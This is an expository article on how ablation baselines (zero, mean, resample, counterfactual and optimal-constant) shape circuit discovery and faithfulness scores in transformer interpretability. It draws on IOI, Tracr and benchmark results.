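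For resampling to agree with the constants, wrong information must also lead to about the same result as missing information, because resampling keeps the constant part but adds information from another input. The measurements can differ greatly when that information points to a wrong answer. Even if every baseline shows no effect, the component may be a dormant backup, which none of them can detect while the main components are working.

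## How the choice changes circuits and their scores

Testing one attention head means replacing one of GPT-2 small's 156 components and letting the rest run normally, but testing a circuit means replacing almost everything. Li and Janson draw the model as a graph with 32,491 connections, so testing a circuit of 1,000 connections means ablating the other 97 percent. The output layer alone has 157 incoming connections, one from the input embedding and one from each head and MLP block.

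Small errors can add up over so many replacements. Suppose a circuit keeps seven of those 157 connections, and replacing each of the other 150 shifts the logit difference by 0.1. One such shift hardly matters next to the intact model's logit difference of 3.56, but 150 shifts in the same direction add up to 15. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 1.2. Zeroing can produce the larger total because it removes the same constants on every prompt, and their effects may not cancel. Resampling from separate donors tends to produce the smaller total.

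In practice, different baselines give different loss gaps. When Li and Janson ablated components one at a time on IOI, the average loss gap under resampling was 1.4 times the gap under task means. For the best circuits they found with 1,000 connections, the gap under resampling was about three times as large.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test. They started from the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, and from its original score of 87 percent. The score is

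100 · (the ablated model's average logit difference) / (the full model's average logit difference),

so at 100 the isolated circuit prefers the right name as strongly, on average, as the whole model does. In the original test, Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with their averages over ABC prompts. They also kept each circuit head only at the token positions where the circuit uses it, and ablated it elsewhere.

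| Change to the original test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of averaging | Lower, but statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ignore the token positions in the circuit's definition | Consistently lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than with the other order |
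| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The first row is surprising because ablating connections is the stricter test. Ablating only the heads outside a circuit leaves every connection among the circuit's own heads intact, including connections that aren't part of the circuit. Ablating those extra connections too raised the score, and the median was well over 100 percent when the ablation respected the circuit's token positions. The isolated circuit therefore favored the right name more strongly than the intact model did, so the extra connections must have weakened that effect on balance. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because this version of the test, of all those they tried, best matches what Wang and colleagues claimed about the model.

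Resampling and the size of the reference set probably affect the score for the same reason. An average over n random prompts equals the true mean μ plus a sampling error:

variance of the replacement = (variance of the activation) / n.

Averaging over a single prompt (n = 1) is resample ablation, so resample and mean ablation are two ends of one scale. With about seven prompts per template, as Wang and colleagues used, the typical error in the mean is still 38 percent of the activation's normal spread. With 100 prompts, it is 10 percent. If this error pushes the model towards particular wrong names, the score should rise as n grows, and Miller and colleagues found that it rose steadily. The original 87 percent therefore includes some damage from a small reference set.

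The last row of the table changes how the scores are averaged, with no change to the model. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so dividing one average by the other gives 100 percent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. When the full model gives the two names nearly equal logits, the percentage can be enormous. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 scores 30,000 percent on a prompt where the full model has 0.01. Miller and colleagues found prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

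Even without these outliers, scores varied so much between prompts that the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points. A circuit that scores 40 percent on half the prompts and 160 percent on the other half averages 100 percent, although it doesn't reproduce the model on any of them. Miller and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a circuit's worst-case score as well as its average.

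Two other circuits suggest that no simple correction converts scores from one baseline to another. The first, in a four-layer attention-only model, completes argument names in the documentation of Python functions. Its discoverers had tested it by resampling whole heads. The choice between means and resampling mattered most for connections, where the circuit did much better with means, whereas on IOI the clear difference was for whole heads. Miller and colleagues think that the discoverers would have trusted their circuit less if they had resampled connections, and more if they had replaced them with their means. The documentation circuit also scored poorly when it was kept only at its stated token positions, the opposite of the effect on IOI, which suggests that it matters at other positions too.

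The other circuit comes from Pythia-2.8B, which has to recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When all the model's activations were replaced with averages, it answered correctly about a third of the time, as it would by guessing at random. When they were resampled, it answered correctly 0 percent of the time, because every donor prompt named a player of a different sport and so supplied a wrong answer. The circuit also scored 0 percent under resampling, but far more under means. Subtracting the score of a fully ablated model, as Arora and colleagues do, would not raise the circuit's resampling score, because both scores are 0. Miller and colleagues do not fault the circuit's discoverers for this, because they wanted to find where the model recalls the sport and never claimed to have the full circuit.

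### A connection that belongs to the circuit under one baseline only

Nobody knows the true circuit of a trained language model, so we can't tell from a difference in scores which test is right. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a transformer's weights. One of these programs, X-Proportion, computes, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are x. For the input y, x, z, x, w, it outputs 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4.

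The compiled model has two layers with one head each, but it uses only the MLP block of the first layer and the head of the second. The MLP block marks each character as x or not x, and the head averages these marks over all positions up to the current one. The head needs the marks from the MLP block and the order of the positions directly from the input embedding.

The connection from the input to the head carries the whole embedding, which includes each character's identity and position, but the head uses only the position. The third position has the same code in every string, so a donor's embedding there contains the wrong character but the right code. Resampling the connection therefore changes nothing, and the connection is not part of the smallest circuit that works.

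Zeroing the connection deletes the code along with the character, so the head no longer has information about which characters came earlier. If it gave all five characters equal weight, it would output 0.4 everywhere, which is wrong at four of the five positions. Under zero ablation, the circuit therefore has to include the connection.

An average taken separately at each position preserves the positional code, because the code at a given position is the same in every prompt. A single average over all positions gives every position the same vector, which removes the information about order just as zeroing does. An optimal constant shared across positions has the same effect. Li and Janson test circuits with such constants, so their circuits need a connection to supply position in cases where circuits tested with matched prompts do not.

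The X-Proportion model also made search methods look worse than they were. The developers of ACDC, a program that searches for circuits automatically, had compared three such methods on it and on a compiled model that reverses a string. They took the connections that the models need under zero ablation as the correct answer. But all three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, which gives no reason to keep a connection that carries only position, so they appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues instead used the connections that the models need under resampling, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly. For two of the methods, they also changed the search to rank connections instead of whole components, so the baseline accounts for only part of the improvement there. ACDC already worked on connections, and its improvement came only from the change in the correct answer.

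### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude from this case that a set of prompts has no best circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation method. In their words, "The ablation partly determines the task." On IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include the components that make the model output a name, and mean ablation if it should include only those that select the right name.

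The conclusion is convincing where two baselines remove different information. The researcher has to decide whether working out the order of the characters is part of computing a proportion. But the recommendation for IOI depends on the reference set. Taking the mean over general text, rather than over IOI or ABC prompts, would require much the same circuit as zero ablation.

It is less convincing where two baselines remove the same information. Averaging and resampling over ABC prompts both keep what those prompts have in common and discard what varies, but the IOI circuit scored lower under resampling. One could say that resampling sets a harder task, in which the circuit has to produce the right name while the other components push the output toward something else. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues make a similar point about matched prompts. If the counterfactual prompt contains a random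 name, they write, the task becomes choosing the right name over that one rather than just producing it.

The intact model never receives such contradictory signals, so a circuit's failure to overcome them is weak evidence about how the model solves IOI. On this view, the lower score under resampling comes mostly from spoofing rather than from a difference in the task. Someone who wants to know how well a circuit withstands misleading input could reasonably prefer to treat resampling as a different task.

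### Searching for a circuit while training the constants

Scoring a finished circuit with optimal constants is straightforward, since the researcher trains one set of constants for it. Searching for a circuit is harder, because the best constants change with every candidate. Li and Janson look for the set of connections C that minimises

(the loss gap with everything outside C ablated) + (a penalty that grows with the size of C).

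In its simplest form, the penalty adds λ to the objective for each connection kept, so keeping a connection is worthwhile only if removing it would raise the loss by more than λ. Their version also adds a term that discourages circuits from spreading over many components.

Two older search methods cannot use optimal constants properly. ACDC starts with the full graph and goes through the connections in turn, removing each one if doing so raises the loss by less than a threshold. With optimal constants, it would need a new training run for each of the 32,491 decisions, which would take about 23 days at one minute per run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection on its own, and keeps the connections with the largest effects. It cannot fit the constants to a circuit because it scores the connections before the circuit has been chosen.

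Li and Janson avoid the problem by training the constants during the search. Their method, uniform gradient sampling, gives each connection a probability θ of belonging to the circuit and repeats these steps:

1. For each prompt, draw a weight α for every connection. Most weights are 1, which keeps the connection, or 0, which ablates it. A few are random numbers in between.
2. Run the model with α · A(x) + (1 − α) · a on each connection, where a is the current constant for component A.
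3. Use the gradient of the loss with respect to the intermediate weights, together with the penalty, to adjust each θ.
4. Adjust the constants to lower the loss.

The intermediate weights make it possible to judge many connections at once. For a single connection, with the others fixed,

loss at α = 1 − loss at α = 0 = the average of dL/dα over α between 0 and 1.

A gradient at a random α is therefore an unbiased estimate of how keeping the connection affects the loss, provided that no other connection has an intermediate weight. The method assumes that a few others with intermediate weights do not interfere much. It gives each connection an intermediate weight with probability θ(1 − θ), which is 25 percent at θ = 0.5 but only about 1 percent at θ = 0.99, so the search concentrates on undecided connections.

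Training α directly would be simpler, but it tends to leave connections partly on. That would not answer whether the circuit needs them.

Step 4 trains the constants only on connections with α = 0. Otherwise they would be fitted to mixtures with the real activation. In the earlier example where a component outputs 2 or 6 and the network squares that output, the best constant is 3.46 when it replaces the output completely and about 4.18 when it makes up half of a mixture with the real output.

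All of a component's ablated connections share one constant. Li and Janson worry that training a separate constant for each connection could add to the model's computing capacity because there would be so many constants, even though they would also carry no information about the input.

At the end, the search keeps the connections with θ above 0.5. Nearly all θ values are close to 0 or 1 by then, so the exact cut-off has little effect. Li and Janson then discard the constants and train new ones for the final score, so that the circuit is scored in the same way as those from ACDC and EAP.

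The search also does better than the older methods when it uses ordinary baselines. Under counterfactual ablation on IOI, it found a circuit of 385 connections with a loss gap of 0.220. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss had about twice as many connections.

### Circuit size against loss

Among IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the best one found with optimal ablation had a loss gap 32 percent lower than that of the best one found with counterfactual ablation, 62 percent lower than with mean ablation and 88 percent lower than with resample ablation. The differences were larger for smaller circuits. A researcher who sets a maximum loss gap will therefore report a smaller circuit with optimal ablation than with any of the other three methods.

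For these figures, Li and Janson ran a separate search for each baseline instead of scoring one circuit in four ways, so each search could find the connections that suited its baseline. Resampling did badly even with a circuit chosen for it.

The random-circuit control described earlier for optimal constants gives the losses themselves under all four baselines. Its circuits for year completion had 200 to 300 connections.

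| Task and circuit | Mean | Resampled value | Counterfactual value | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, random | 4.529 | 6.527 | 4.264 | 2.723 |
| IOI, searched | 0.264 | 1.779 | 0.191 | 0.176 |
| Year completion, random | 1.010 | 2.109 | 1.785 | 0.900 |
| Year completion, searched | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.029 |

Every baseline separates the searched circuits from the random ones by a wide margin, so the choice of baseline matters little for telling a good circuit from an arbitrary one, but it matters more for judging how good a circuit is. On IOI, the searched circuit's loss is ten times as high under resampling as under optimal ablation.

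In the last row, unlike in the main result, counterfactual ablation has a lower loss than optimal ablation, probably because Li and Janson trained the constants only briefly in this control. With full training, optimal ablation had by far the lowest losses on this task too. A researcher who stops training early can therefore rank the baselines in the wrong order.

### Hand-found circuits as a yardstick

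Li and Janson also compared the searched circuits with circuits other researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had 29 percent lower loss than the hand-found circuit on IOI and 42 percent lower loss on year completion. Under the other baselines, circuits with fewer connections than the hand-found ones had 84 to 85 percent lower loss on IOI and 70 to 84 percent lower loss on year completion. The hand-found IOI circuit's loss is therefore about 1.4 times the best achievable under optimal ablation, but more than six times the best achievable under any of the other baselines.

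They argue that the hand-found circuits probably contain the important parts, because the people who found them studied the model's mechanism in detail. If a baseline makes such a circuit look far from optimal, the gap probably comes from something other than missing important parts, and spoofing by the ablated components is the obvious candidate.

Researchers found the hand-found circuits before optimal ablation existed, so the circuits' good scores cannot come from having been selected with optimal constants. This makes the comparison fairer than many. But it still assumes that the circuits are close to correct, which is what a score is supposed to test. If the hand-found IOI circuit lacks important connections, the poor scores it gets under some baselines are correct.

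Trained constants could also make circuits look more alike than they are. If a hand-found circuit omits a connection that mainly raises the scores of all names, a constant elsewhere can supply that effect. The omission then barely worsens the circuit's performance under optimal ablation, though it may worsen it noticeably under other baselines.

The scores may also be affected by translating the circuits from one graph to another, since a circuit can lose something in the process. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit in terms of attention heads and treated the MLP blocks as part of the paths between them, whereas in Li and Janson's graph each MLP block has its own connections. The comparison is good evidence that the older baselines exaggerate the faults of hand-found circuits, but it does not show by how much.

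### Finding circuits with one baseline and testing them with another

Mueller and colleagues compared baselines on more models and tasks. They ran EAP with three different replacement values and then tested all the resulting circuits with counterfactual ablation. EAP estimates the effect of ablating a connection as

(replacement − original activation) · (gradient of the metric with respect to that input).

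The baseline therefore affects the score through the first factor. When the baseline is a matched prompt, that factor is zero wherever the two prompts produce the same activation, so connections that carry only shared information score zero. When it is a mean, the factor also includes everything that distinguishes the current prompt from the average one.

To avoid depending on one circuit size, they measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them. Their distance score is the area between the resulting curve and 1, the value for a perfect match. It penalises circuits that overshoot, like the IOI circuit with its score of over 100 percent, just as it penalises those that fall short. They also report a second score that rewards overshooting, for researchers who want the parts that help performance. The table gives the distance score, where lower is better,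 for the cases in which they tested all three baselines.

| Model and task | Mean | Counterfactual value | Optimal constant | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, IOI | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

Circuits found with matched prompts also beat those found with means in all eight other combinations of model and task, which included Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. On easy science questions in Gemma, for example, the circuit found with matched prompts scored 0.04 and the one found with means scored 0.22.

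Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the circuits found with matched prompts were tested with the same kind of ablation used to find them. The result is therefore a reason to search and test with the same baseline, but only a weak reason to prefer matched prompts in general.

In one experiment, they avoided the mismatch by training a small model to perform IOI with a known circuit, which let them check directly whether EAP ranked the right connections highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, EAP scored 0.78 with means, 0.77 with optimal constants and 0.73 with matched prompts. This reverses the order in the table, and the large advantage of matched prompts disappears. The differences are small and come from a single model, so they do not establish that means are better.

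The benchmark does not include Li and Janson's full method. To save compute, Mueller and colleagues trained the constants first and gave them to EAP as fixed values, so the constants could not adapt to the circuit. They ran uniform gradient sampling only with matched prompts. It scored 0.03 on IOI in both models, but 0.20 on multiple choice in Qwen, where plain EAP scored 0.07.

### Checks from 2026

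Li and Subramani also used different replacement values for finding and testing circuits. They found circuits with gradient methods based on matched prompts, then zeroed the circuits to see how much accuracy the model lost. In their main setting, they took the top 10 percent of components for each prompt and kept those that appeared in this group for at least half of a task's prompts.

At the level of heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were stable across prompts but not specific to a task. With the more widely used of the two search methods, the recurring components made up a median of 88.6 percent of each prompt's circuit. But zeroing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than zeroing the circuits of other tasks.

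Zero ablation could produce that second result by itself. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5 and 98.5 percent of these circuits. If later layers rely on the blocks' constant output, zeroing that output will damage every task, even if the blocks carry no task-specific information. But the conclusions also held when Li and Subramani reran the experiments with mean ablation, so missing constants alone probably don't explain the lack of specificity.

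In their comparison of search methods, two methods applied to the same task found circuits with an average overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits). One of the methods found circuits for two different tasks that had an overlap of 0.56. If changing the search method alters a circuit this much, a difference between circuits found with two baselines does not necessarily mean that the baselines revealed two mechanisms.

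In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference directly. The models had to copy a token from earlier in a sequence, so after A B C D and later A B C, they should output D. The researchers divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often tokens occur in the training data, and added a control that sampled tokens by their frequency. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

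The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also helped in the other bands, so the differences may not mean that the models copy rare and common tokens in different ways. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within a single band also produced different circuits that did the same job. Makou and colleagues call the mismatch phantom specialisation. They suggest that when a search removes connections one by one, several are often equally good, so small differences in the input can determine which one is kept.

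The tests can detect real specialisation when it exists. Small transformers were trained on an artificial task with two rules, one that required copying from the prompt and another that required recalling a memorised pair. Direct ablations showed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and in these models the circuits for the two rules differed in function as well as structure.

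Makou and colleagues also found that testing by component instead of by connection can hide the problem. This looser test keeps every outgoing connection of any component that sends at least one connection in the circuit. It raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the connections the search selected. On the IOI circuit, by contrast, the looser test gave the lower score. The measures differ, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, while the logit difference of an isolated circuit can exceed the full model's. The extra connections can also help or hinder the circuit, so a researcher cannot assume that the looser test always raises the score.

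The same precautions apply when comparing circuits found with two different baselines. Running the search several times with each baseline shows how much the circuits vary even when the baseline stays the same, and testing every circuit under both baselines shows whether the differences affect performance. They do in the X-Proportion model, where the circuit found with resample ablation fails under zero ablation because it lacks the connection that supplies position.
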